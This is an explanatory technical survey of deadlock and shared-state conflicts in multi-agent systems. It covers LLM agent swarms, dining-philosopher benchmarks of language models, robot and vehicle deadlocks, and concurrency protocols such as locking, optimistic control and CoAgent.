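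A monitor can send fewer probes by waiting a few seconds before each one, since most requests are answered by then and need no probe. With a five-second delay, probe traffic stayed near zero until services began to block one another. The delay also slows detection. In a run with 11,000 services, a deadlock formed after about three seconds and the alarm came at eight. The proofs cover only probes sent immediately, so the evidence for the delayed version comes from tests. For agents whose model calls take minutes, a five-second delay hardly matters, and neither would sending three times as many short messages.

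### Finding arrows that nobody reports

Message monitors get their arrows from requests and answers. Robots, cars and players in a game often wait without sending a request, so a monitor has to get their arrows from another source.

In *SyncPlan*, an arrow from one agent to another means that the first is waiting for the second. The arrows come from wait steps that the coordinator writes into the plan, each of which specifies a teammate and the step that the teammate must start or finish first. Software checks for deadlock at every frame of the game. When an agent is about to wait for a teammate, the software tests whether the teammate is already waiting for that agent, directly or through others. If A waits for B and B waits for C, and C is about to wait for A, the software follows the arrows from A to C and reports that the new wait would close a cycle. Otherwise it adds the arrow, and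 deletes it when the wait ends. If each agent waits for at most one other, a test takes no more steps than there are agents.

The cycle check does not cover waits for events in the game. For these waits, a small neural network estimates whether the game has changed so much that the plan is out of date. In validation tests, it detected 99% of outdated plans, but about 27% of its alarms were false.

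You, Zhu and colleagues tested their coordinator, SyncPlan, on two games. In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup, it completed 96.1% of tasks under normal conditions, against 91.3% for the best rival coordinator based on a language model. In Honor of Kings, where it directed up to five heroes against a chosen enemy, it succeeded in 86.3% of tasks, against 71.4% for the best rival. Much of the second gap came from training, since SyncPlan reached only 74.4% with an untrained model. None of the reported comparisons removes the cycle check alone, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The teams were also far smaller than a swarm of hundreds.

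Self-driving cars don't report which cars they are waiting for, so *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) infers this from their movement. The tool searches for traffic situations in which simulated cars deadlock. It draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has moved at less than about a centimetre a second for five seconds and the two cars' predicted paths cross at the same place and time. The stopped car's path is predicted from how it was moving before it stopped. A cycle of these arrows counts as a deadlock. In one case, a car joining a highway slowed down to fall in behind another, which slowed down to avoid it, and both stopped.

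Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems on four road layouts and reviewed recordings of the reported deadlocks. They compared their detector with a simple timer that counted any car stuck for long enough. The table shows the detector's number of reports, averaged over five repeats and summed across the layouts, and how well each method performed.

| Driving system | Deadlocks reported | Confirmed by people | Precision of inferred arrows | Precision of timer |
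|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach, a trained neural network | 65.4 | 46.4 | 68% | 46% |
| OpenCDA, whose cars communicate | 122.8 | 48.2 | 40% | 20% |

Precision is the share of reports that people confirmed. The arrows clearly improved on the timer, but many reports were still false. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the number of reports, including false ones, that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, but the two driving systems had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks.

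A wrong prediction of a car's path can create a false arrow, and a car that looks stuck after five seconds may drive on after ten. People reviewed only the deadlocks that the tool reported, so nobody knows how many it missed. The simulator also gave the cars the exact position of everything, whereas real cars have to estimate positions from sensor data.

The cycle search is equally simple in all three systems, but they differ in reliability because of how they identify the waits that the arrows represent. Rowicki and colleagues could prove that false alarms never occur, because a request and its answer define exactly when a wait begins and ends. A monitor that guessed at waits from coding agents' notes and chat messages would be closer to STCLocker. Where designers control the agents, having the agents declare each wait in a fixed form is safer.

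### Breaking the deadlock

Once a monitor has found a deadlock, something has to remove one of the arrows in the cycle. Databases usually abort one transaction, called the victim, or roll it back to an earlier state so that the others can proceed. The victim has to be in the cycle, since stopping D, which is outside it, would free no other agent. If several cycles share an agent, stopping that agent may break them all.

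Among the remaining candidates, the least disruptive victim is usually the one that would lose the least work. For a language-model agent, the lost work includes the model calls it would have to repeat and everything it has learned about the task since it began. Any emails it has sent or changes it has made to a live system also matter, because a restart doesn't undo them.

Without a central monitor, the agents also need a rule for choosing which one to abort. If A, B and C each detect the cycle, all three may abort when one would have been enough. DDMon's probes carry a list of the services they have passed through, so each alarm identifies the members of the cycle. A fixed rule, such as aborting the agent that started last, then selects the same agent no matter which one raises the alarm.

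Preemption is gentler, because it takes away one resource and lets the agent continue. A could give up the test machine to C and run its own tests later. With language-model agents, it may be possible to drop a requirement instead. C has refused to review anything until it has run its own tests. If the principal tells C to do the review first, B unlocks the data, A runs its tests, and no agent loses any work. A database cannot do this, because a transaction has no other way to do its job.

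Replanning changes the order of the work. In one Overcooked game, the original plan sent both cooks through the same square, and each waited for the other. After the alarm, the coordinator wrote a new plan in which one cook waited for the other to pass, and both finished their deliveries. But a new plan replaces every agent's list of steps, including those of agents that were making good progress.

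A false alarm can therefore do damage. You et al. tested versions of SyncPlan that replanned at fixed short intervals, even when nothing was wrong. In normal Overcooked games, success fell from 96% to 18% with one interval and 29% with another. They attribute such losses to replanning that interrupts plans halfway through. This is a good reason to confirm a deadlock before acting on it, even if the check takes a few more seconds.

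A repair can also lead to another deadlock. If the monitor restarts A with the same instructions, A will reserve the machine and then ask for the data. If B has locked the data again by then, the same cycle returns. When several victims restart at the same moment, they may collide repeatedly, and a random delay before each restart makes this less likely. The monitor could still choose the same victim every time. To prevent that, it can always stop the youngest agent in the cycle and let a restarted agent keep its original start time. The agent will then eventually become the oldest in the swarm and no longer be at risk.

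The monitor can test a proposed repair on a copy of the graph before carrying it out. This catches any cycle among the waits it knows about, but not cycles created by later requests. If the same agents deadlock again after a repair, choosing another victim is unlikely to help for long. A and B need a rule that makes both reserve the machine before the data.

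## Why identical agents block one another

Copies of one program are especially prone to deadlock. When they have the same goal and see the same situation, they tend to make the same move at the same time, and a move that would be sensible for one agent alone can block them all.

### Five philosophers, one program

Dijkstra's five philosophers block one another because they all reach for the left fork first. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no rule shared by all the philosophers can solve this problem without using randomness. Lecture notes from MPRI (2007), a master's programme in Paris, list the conditions for this result: all the philosophers run the same code and start in the same state, the forks are all alike, and there is no central controller or shared memory. The rule also has to work in whatever order the philosophers act, so it fails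 if even one order leaves them blocked.

If all five philosophers follow the same rule and act in step, none of them ever eats, whatever the rule is. *Dining Philosophers, Leader Election and Ring Size problems, in the quantum setting* (2017) outlines the proof, which rests on symmetry: if the table looks the same from every seat at the start of a round, it still does at the end. Every philosopher sees the same thing, so the rule makes them all do the same thing. If one reaches left, all five do, and each gets a different fork. If one puts a fork back, so do the other four. If one philosopher ever ate, all five would have to be eating at the same time, which would take ten forks, and there are only five.

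The theorem rules out a guarantee against deadlock, but it doesn't make deadlock likely, since agents with slightly different timing may never synchronize. A designer who wants a guarantee has to give up one of the theorem's conditions.

The rule of taking the lower-numbered fork first drops the assumption that the forks are identical. Coding agents can often follow such a rule without extra setup, because files already have names and every agent can lock them in alphabetical order. The rule is harder to follow when an agent doesn't know in advance which files it will need. If it has locked "parser" and then discovers that it also needs "lexer", it has to release "parser" and start again.

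Another option is to give the philosophers different roles. If even one philosopher reaches right first, they can't all hold their left forks at once while waiting for their right. In a common version, even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left. Somebody has to assign the numbers, which is easy when one principal starts all the agents and harder when agents from different firms meet.

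Lehmann and Rabin's solution uses chance. In the version that *Proving time bounds for randomized distributed algorithms* describes, each philosopher picks a side at random, waits for that fork and takes it. If the other fork is free, they take it too and eat. If not, they put the first fork back and choose again at random. When all five act in step, the probability that they all pick the same side and have to try again is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Otherwise at least one of them gets both forks. The probability of ten failures in a row is below one in a trillion. A random delay before reaching works similarly, but chance decides when each philosopher moves.

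According to *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, Lehmann and Rabin's coin-toss algorithms fail for most patterns of sharing other than a ring, and coding agents seldom share files in a ring. In the paper's solution, each philosopher assigns random numbers to the adjacent forks, so the group gradually builds an ordering without a central authority.

### Language models at the table

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies of one model may act differently. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested whether this randomness prevents deadlock. Five copies of a model sat in a ring for up to 30 steps. At each step, a copy read a description of its own state and its two forks, then chose to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held, or wait. A copy that held both forks at the end of a step ate, then automatically put them down. If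 two copies reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered copy got it. The instructions explained deadlock and asked the copies to avoid it, to eat as many meals as possible in total, and to share the meals fairly. In the basic version, the copies could not send messages.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that deadlocked when all five copies moved at once and when they took turns. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which are wide because each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes.

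| Agent | Episodes | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, taking turns | Group meals per step, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 0.271 |
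| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 0.146 |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 0.303 |

Taking turns breaks the symmetry, because each copy sees what the one before it has done. Three of the models never deadlocked when they took turns. The other two failed mostly by waiting. Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini. In Claude's failed episodes, no copy got two forks or released one before time ran out.

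When all agents moved at once, random agents deadlocked less often than any of the models, although their interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's. Random choices are good at breaking symmetry, but GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok ate nearly 50% more meals per step than the random agents, so a low deadlock rate alone is not a sign of good coordination.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept to Gemini, the model that deadlocked most, and changed its instructions and what the copies could tell one another.

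| Condition (five copies of Gemini, all at once) | Episodes | Deadlock | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
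| Rules of the table but no stated goal | 20 | 100.0% (83.9–100.0) | 0.000 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at random | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Odd–even rule | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.733 |

A single round of messages made no detectable difference. All the copies write at the same time, so they can all announce the left fork and then have to act without negotiating again. With three rounds, they can revise their plans after reading the others'. They did what they had announced about 76% of the time, which was evidently enough for the messages to help. The extra rounds required four to five times as many model calls.

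A paragraph of instructions worked as well and added no overhead. The paper calls the odd–even rule "resource ordering", but the rule gives the philosophers different roles and doesn't number the forks. The advice to predict the neighbours' moves also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab forks at the same time, so that hint may have helped as much as any reasoning about others.

Of all the conditions, the odd–even rule produced the most meals but divided them least equally, scoring 0.409 on a scale where 1 means that everyone eats equally often. Under this rule, neighbours reach for the same fork first, and the lower-numbered neighbour wins every tie. All 20 episodes had the same score and the same number of meals, which suggests that the copies followed the rule exactly.

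### What the benchmark can support

The deadlock rates in *DPBench* include some episodes that were not strictly deadlocks. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every agent holds one fork, although an agent could still release its fork at the next step. It also counts episodes that run out of time before every agent has eaten enough. The figures are better read as rates of failure to coordinate, which are still useful to a designer.

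Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model deadlocks. Their evidence for the protocol's effect is strong for Gemini, but they tested longer negotiations and alternative instructions on no other model. Under the basic protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked much less often than Gemini, with no overlap between the intervals for their deadlock rates, so both the protocol and the model appear to matter.

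Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the odd–even rule, because a circular wait is logically impossible as long as the agents obey it. There is no such proof for three rounds of messages, and agents that compete for files thousands of times a day would soon deadlock even if the failure rate were only 1%.

The most misleading result is that larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten copies instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%, Llama's from 77% to 17%, and that of random play from 13% to zero. A ring of philosophers deadlocks only if every philosopher holds exactly one fork, which becomes less likely with each added member even if nobody behaves any better. Suppose the copies err independently, and all five err at once with a probability of 7.4% at each of the 30 steps, which produces a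 deadlock in 90% of episodes. Ten copies that err just as often all err at once with a probability of 0.074², or about 0.55%, at each step. Only 15% of episodes then deadlock, which is well within the interval for Gemini's 10% (3.5–25.6%). But larger groups are not necessarily safer, because a swarm of hundreds isn't one big ring. Any two agents that share two files can form a ring of their own, and 300 agents make 44,850 pairs.

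The makers of all five models have since replaced them. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) reports a similar test with a partly different set of models. At a table of five, the small open model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87 to 90% of episodes, with or without extra reinforcement learning. Four closed models and the open model Mistral-Small 24B stayed below 54%. Episodes in which nobody ate could still earn a high reward, so a developer who watched only the reward during training could miss the problem.

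A model can find the solution when it plans for the whole table. In *TraceFix* (2026), a language model had to design a protocol for seven philosophers, and its first attempt made them take the forks in a fixed order. A more capable model playing a single philosopher might also think of this rule, but it can rely on the rule only if the others adopt it. Being identical may help, since copies of one model are likely to think of the same rule. How often the newest models would coordinate this way without instructions is an open question.

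### Robots that stop one another

Robots can block each other without any forks, because each may need the space that the other occupies. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed a common kind of controller that steers each robot straight towards its goal but limits how fast it may approach other robots. For two robots that meet head-on, the limit on their closing speed is

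γ(*d*² − *D*²) / 2*d*,

where *d* is the distance between them, *D* is the required safety distance, and γ sets how abruptly they may brake. If *D* is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second, they can close at 1.33 metres a second when they are 3 metres apart, but at less than 0.1 when they are 1.1 metres apart. At exactly 1 metre the limit is zero.

Each robot then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it would choose alone. If both robots and both goals lie on one line, that velocity never has a sideways component, so neither robot turns. They slow down and stop at the safety distance, short of their goals. Grover and colleagues describe this as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards the goal cancels the push of the safety constraint. They proved that the robots still deadlock if one controller is more aggressive than the other. The difference changes when each robot starts to brake,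 but it makes neither robot turn. To break the symmetry, the robots must therefore differ in a way that affects the blocked move.

They also proved that three identical robots get stuck if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to cross to the opposite side. Three real robots did stall in an experiment. Two robots were harder to deadlock because their starting directions had to match perfectly and sensor noise interfered, so the experimenters started them in a deadlock.

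A small random push gets stalled robots moving, but the same controller can stall them again. Grover and colleagues instead had the robots circle each other at the safety distance until they swapped places, then drive to their goals. They proved this works for two robots, extended it to three, and demonstrated both cases in simulation and on real robots.

Circling requires room. Where there is enough, a shared rule can be sufficient, since two robots that both swerve right will pass each other. A doorway that admits only one robot is more like the philosophers' table, because one robot has to go first. In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) survey methods for doorways, crossings and other tight spots, including fixed rules of the road and auctions for the right of way. They note that people usually get through such places by slightly changing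 speed.

### Changing speed before the doorway

Robots can copy this if they notice the symmetry early enough. The survey measures it with a liveness function, which is the angle between two arrows. One arrow points from robot A to robot B, and the other shows A's velocity relative to B's:

ℓ = arccos [ (*p*_B − *p*_A) · (*v*_A − *v*_B) / ( |*p*_B − *p*_A| |*v*_A − *v*_B| + ε ) ].

*p* is position, *v* is velocity, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The signs are chosen so that an angle of zero means a collision course. If A and B approach a crossing at right angles, from equal distances and at equal speeds, the two arrows line up and ℓ is zero. If B slows to half A's speed, ℓ rises to about 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees.

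*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) uses almost exactly this value as its threshold for stepping in. When ℓ falls to 0.3 or below, its controller changes a robot's speed but not its path, aiming for one robot to go at least twice as fast as the other. The factor of two comes from the tightest case, where both robots are one body length from the crossing and the leader has to travel two lengths to clear it while the other travels one. If the robots were further away, a smaller difference in speed would be enough.

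In simulation, two quadrotor drones using the method reached their goals in all 50 runs at a doorway and all 50 at an intersection. Without the speed changes, the drones collided in every run. This comparison shows that the method prevented collisions, but it gives less direct evidence about deadlock. A rival controller did deadlock in all 50 intersection runs. Every method in the study either succeeded in all 50 runs of a scenario or failed in all 50, so the runs probably varied very little, and 50 successes may be little more evidence than one.

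The method also needs some initial asymmetry. Chen and Chandra's proof that there is a single best change of speed assumes that the robots' speeds already differ. If their speeds are equal, either robot could slow down, and both might. The simulator avoided much of this problem by updating one drone before the other in every cycle, much as taking turns helped the philosophers.

### Help from a planner or a stop signal

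Another approach is to let robots navigate independently and step in only when they stall. In Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, a trained neural network steers each robot along a series of waypoints. Three signals can trigger help:

- A robot and one of its neighbours are both moving slowly, and the neighbour is getting no closer to its target.
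- A robot has not reached its next waypoint within a set time.
- Two robots are each other's most urgent collision risk, and a collision or near miss is imminent.

Software then draws a small grid around the robot and its neighbours and plans a joint sequence of moves that lets them pass. If a solution exists, the planner is certain to find it as long as every connected part of the grid has at least two free cells. The rest of the swarm carries on as before. Wang and colleagues simulated four, six and eight robots that had to swap sides through a doorway or along a corridor. A run succeeded only if every robot arrived in time without a collision.

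| | Doorway: 4 robots | 6 | 8 | Corridor: 4 robots | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 15.63% | 47.95% | 39.34% | 8.82% | 0% | 0% |
| With local planning | 100% | 98.44% | 95.45% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports 100 trials per setting, but 98.44% can't be a share of 100 trials. It would fit 63 out of 64. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the improvement is still large enough to conclude that, in these two layouts, a brief period of central planning eliminated most of the failures.

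A central program can help even if it plans no routes. In *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), each robot plans its own path and sends it to a central node. The node looks for places where two paths cross at about the same time. It gives priority to the robot nearest the middle of the conflict area and tells any robot whose path conflicts with that robot's to stop outside the area. Since the only command is to stop, robots with different navigation software can share a floor.

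Gupta and colleagues simulated one to ten robots among pillars, with 50 trials for each number. With eight robots, 96% reached their goals within 135 seconds when using the node, compared with 81% without it, and robots without it replanned four times as often. These percentages count individual robots, so they are a less strict measure than Wang and colleagues' success rates. If each of eight robots had an independent 96% chance of arriving, all eight would arrive in 72% of runs. The system also worked in demonstrations with two four-legged robots and with a few small wheeled ones, but the demonstrations were too limited to yield a success rate.

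With nine or ten robots, the results became erratic. The node groups overlapping conflicts, and on a crowded floor these groups merged into one that covered most of the map, so robots had to stop far from any real danger. This merging matters for larger swarms because none of these four methods was tested on more than ten robots. Chandra and colleagues note that most jams in tight spots involve only two to four agents, so a swarm of hundreds might have dozens of separate jams that a local method could clear one by one. That would work only while the jams stay separate, which depends more on how crowded the floor is than on how many robots there are.

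## Conflicts over shared state

Agents that share files or a database can ruin one another's work without stopping. Each agent may finish its task and report success, and the damage may not show until much later. When robots block a doorway, by contrast, they stop moving, so anyone watching can see the problem.

### Reads, writes and their order

A read leaves shared state unchanged, and a write changes it. Two operations by different agents conflict when they access the same item and at least one of them is a write, because the outcome can then depend on which comes first.

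A stale read occurs when an agent acts on something that has changed since the agent read it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a file of helper functions and spends a long time writing a program that calls one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames that function. Both agents do their jobs correctly, but the program does not run.

A lost update occurs when two agents read the same version of a file, change different parts of it, and each write the whole file back. The second write erases the first agent's change, and neither agent gets an error message. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced a loss of this kind in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

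The order of writes can change the result even when no write is lost. If a price is 100 and one agent adds 10 while another doubles it, the result is 220 if the addition comes first and 210 if the doubling does.

The usual standard for judging concurrent changes to shared state is serializability. A run is serializable if its outcome matches what the agents would have produced by working one at a time, in some order. If one agent adds 10 to a price of 100 while another doubles it, the final price can be 220 or 210, depending on the order, but 110 fails the standard because the doubling has been lost.

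Engineers can use a precedence graph to test whether the agents could have produced the same result by working one at a time. The graph has one node per agent, and each conflict adds an arrow from the agent that acted first to the agent that acted second. If the graph has no cycle, the agents could have worked in any order that follows the arrows and produced the same result. If one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to A, no order follows both. The cycle search used for deadlocks works here too, although these arrows record who acted first, and the agents in a cycle may all have finished. The test is slightly too strict, because if a third agent later overwrites the shared item without reading it, the outcome may match a one-at-a-time order despite the cycle.

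### Two successes and a faulty cluster

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured a case in which two agents both completed their tasks but left a system in a bad state. The agents shared a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. A faulty update had given several services the wrong image (a packaged version of a program). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic, for one service called geo. The canary had to use the same image as geo.

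| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the services and finds three with the wrong image, including geo |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still wrong |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs its three services |

Geo now had the right image and its canary had the wrong one. If A had done all its work first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had done all its work first, A would have found four faulty services, including the canary. Either order would have left the canary correct, so the actual outcome is not serializable. The precedence graph has a cycle because A read the list of services before B added to it, and B read geo's image before A replaced it.

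No alarm went off, because the canary was not yet running. It would have served the bad image to customers at the next release.

Lyu and colleagues go too far when they write that no stronger model would have acted differently. A's closing check listed the canary, but A dismissed it as outside its task. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image. That would have helped only because B happened to create the canary before the check. If the timing had differed by a few seconds, A might not have seen the canary at all.

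### How overlaps multiply

Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere. Suppose each agent touches *k* of a project's *m* files, chosen at random. Any one of A's files has a *k*/*m* chance of being among B's, so the two agents have *k*²/*m* files in common on average. As long as that number is small, the expected number of overlapping pairs is about

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *k*²/*m*.

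With 5,000 files and 5 per agent, *k*²/*m* is 0.005. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, of which about 1 overlaps. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs, of which about 100 overlap. Ten times as many agents therefore produce roughly 100 times as many overlaps.

Reading adds to the conflicts, because agents read far more than they write. If each of the twenty agents changes 5 files but reads 100, there will be about 38 cases across the 190 pairs where one agent changes a file the other reads.

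Real agents do not choose files at random. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) examined 577,045 pairs of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that coding agents had written and that were open in the same project at the same time. In 7.38% of the pairs, both requests changed at least one of the same files. Files that were often shared included README.md, which introduces a project, and package.json, which lists the outside software it needs. If twenty agents all have to edit package.json, all 190 pairs of agents overlap, however many other files the project has.

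The formula also counts overlaps, which are a poor guide to conflict. Two agents can safely edit different parts of one file, while pull requests with no files in common can conflict. Subramanian and colleagues found 167 merge conflicts in a sample of 715 pairs of pull requests, and 79 of those conflicts were between pull requests that had changed no file in common. Merging software compares everything that differs between two branches since they split, including other people's changes that one branch picked up. Those changes don't appear in a list of the files each agent edited.

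Tasks can also overlap without any shared file. Among pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no changed file in common, so two agents may well do the same job in different files.

In an earlier study, *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) measured how often such pairs fail to merge by replaying the merge of one pair from each project. 19.8% of pairs conflicted when the same coding product had written both pull requests, and 41.7% when two different products had. In about 27% of the individual conflicts, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in another 15% both had created the same file with different contents.

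The gap between the conflict rates for same-product pairs (19.8%) and mixed pairs (41.7%) is weaker evidence against mixing products than it looks. *AgenticFlict* (2026) reports that some products cause conflicts much more often than others, which affects the rate for mixed pairs. Allowing for this, Subramanian and colleagues would expect 37.4% of mixed pairs to conflict. In the 60 projects that had both kinds of pairs, the rates were 28.3% for same-product pairs and 43.3% for mixed pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

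### Why the standard remedies strain

Locking is the oldest remedy. Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and holds all its locks until it finishes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock blocks all other agents. Two-phase locking guarantees serializability and suits database transactions, which take milliseconds. A language-model agent, however, may think for minutes while holding its locks, which is partly why Cursor's attempt to coordinate coding agents with locks failed. Agents also tend to search a whole project before they start working, so they lock most of it.

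In the canary case, both agents took shared locks during their opening surveys. Each then needed an exclusive lock on something the other had read, and after about 16 seconds they deadlocked. The software aborted B, which had to start again. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents worked one after the other.

Optimistic control uses no locks. Each agent keeps its changes in a private copy, and when it finishes, the system checks whether anything it read has changed. If nothing has, the system applies all the agent's changes at once. Otherwise it discards them and the agent starts again. This works well when tasks are short. Suppose that, on average, other agents make one change every ten minutes, at random times, to the data an agent reads. A one-second task then has a 0.2% chance of failing the check, and a five-minute task has a 39% chance. In the canary case,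 B had read the state of the whole cluster, so any repair by A would make B's check fail. B lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

A more selective check can save some of that work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to publish a data snapshot. An audit note or a failed validation would change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation would make publishing unsafe. Checking the version number would block the agent in both cases, while checking the safety conditions themselves, such as "validation passed", would block it only if validation had failed.

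Zheng and colleagues tested this with scripted actions on a real database. The version check blocked the action after 80% of harmless changes, though this figure depends on the mix of test cases, because the check blocks every action whose version number has changed. A check that reacted to any change anywhere blocked the action after every harmless change. The condition check blocked no actions after harmless changes, and it blocked every unsafe action that its conditions covered. More importantly, it missed all five further hazards that its conditions did not mention, so somebody has to think of the relevant conditions in advance.

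The source of the version number also matters. When the check relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some small models wrote a different number from the one they had read, and that number sometimes matched the new version. When the system used its own record of what the agent had read, there were no unsafe writes.

Partitioned writes avoid these checks by giving each agent its own set of files to change. Agents then cannot overwrite one another, but many learn which files they need only halfway through a job. Partitioning also does not prevent conflicts between one agent's reads and another's writes. The canary agents' writes were already partitioned, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one.

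Fork and merge gives each agent a complete copy of the project, as Carlini did with the compiler agents, and combines the copies later. It works well for code. Yang and colleagues cite a test by Geng and Neubig in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, a single agent scored 57.2%, and agents in one shared workspace scored 55.5%.

Ordinary merging software compares only lines of text, though, so it will combine a renamed function with a program that calls the old name. Xu and colleagues call this a build conflict, because the merged code does not compile. In a semantic conflict, the code compiles but behaves wrongly. Checking the text takes a median of 0.02 seconds per pair, so Subramanian and colleagues advise checking every pair. Finding build and semantic conflicts requires running tests. At five minutes a run, testing all 19,900 pairs among 200 agents would take 69 days of machine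 time. A team can instead merge one change at a time and test after each, which needs only 200 runs, but the last agent waits nearly 17 hours.

Most of these remedies are hard to apply to live systems. Agents can't each have their own copy of a cluster that is serving customers. An agent repairing such a cluster must see what one change does before it chooses the next, so it can't hold its changes back for a final check. Locking is also difficult, because an agent aborted to break a deadlock may already have changed the live system.

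The overhead of the classical methods depends heavily on how often agents collide. In Khan's tests, locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with one model and up to 2.3 times as many with another. An optimistic method added about 8% on one workload. That may be acceptable for a swarm whose agents seldom collide.

### Notifying agents and letting them repair

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent around an agent's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan and to repair part of its own work, neither of which a database transaction can do. The protocol has six rules.

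1. Before the agents start, the software ranks them. The outcome must match what they would have produced by working one at a time in this order.
2. Agents act only through tools that declare which items they read and write. Wherever possible, a tool that writes also comes with an inverse, an action that undoes it.
3. A reading agent sees the changes of agents ranked before it, but not of those ranked after it.
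4. Writes take effect at once. If a write arrives after a later-ranked agent has already changed the same item, the software normally undoes the later-ranked change, applies the new write, and puts the later-ranked change back on top.
5. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the software notifies the later-ranked agent of the new value before its next step. That agent redoes whatever depended on the old value, or carries on if nothing did.
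6. The run ends when no agent has anything left to write and every agent has dealt with its notices.

In the canary case, A ranked before B. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, reread geo and saw that only the canary's image depended on the old value. B corrected the image with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's write. Under optimistic control, redoing the work took about 29 seconds.

Notices of changes must travel in one direction only. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, one agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each learns of the other's changes and corrects its own number, both numbers keep shrinking and neither agent ever finishes, which is a livelock. With a fixed ranking, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and ignores changes to *y*. The second learns that *x* is 4, sets *y* to 2 and stops.

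The inverse actions need preparation. The system cannot rebuild a deleted database on its own, so the deletion tool saves a copy of the tables and their contents before deleting it, and keeps a script ready that would restore it. The tool keeps the copy until the agent's work is final. Emails and payments have no inverse, so CoAgent holds them back until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. In a swarm of 200, the last agent might have to wait for 199 others before sending an email. Inverse actions also cannot undo effects outside the system. If a customer has already ordered at a wrong price, restoring the old price does not cancel the order.

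Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten workloads, five from a simulated office and five from a live cluster. For each, they took an existing task and wrote a second one designed to conflict with it. They ran every method ten times on each workload.

| Method | Average speed, with one at a time as 1 | Canary case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s, correct |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s, wrong |
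| Locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s, correct |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s, correct |

Uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic concurrency control caused an average of 0.95 agent aborts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. Each trial had only two agents, and the tasks were designed to make them conflict, so these figures reflect heavier contention than is typical.

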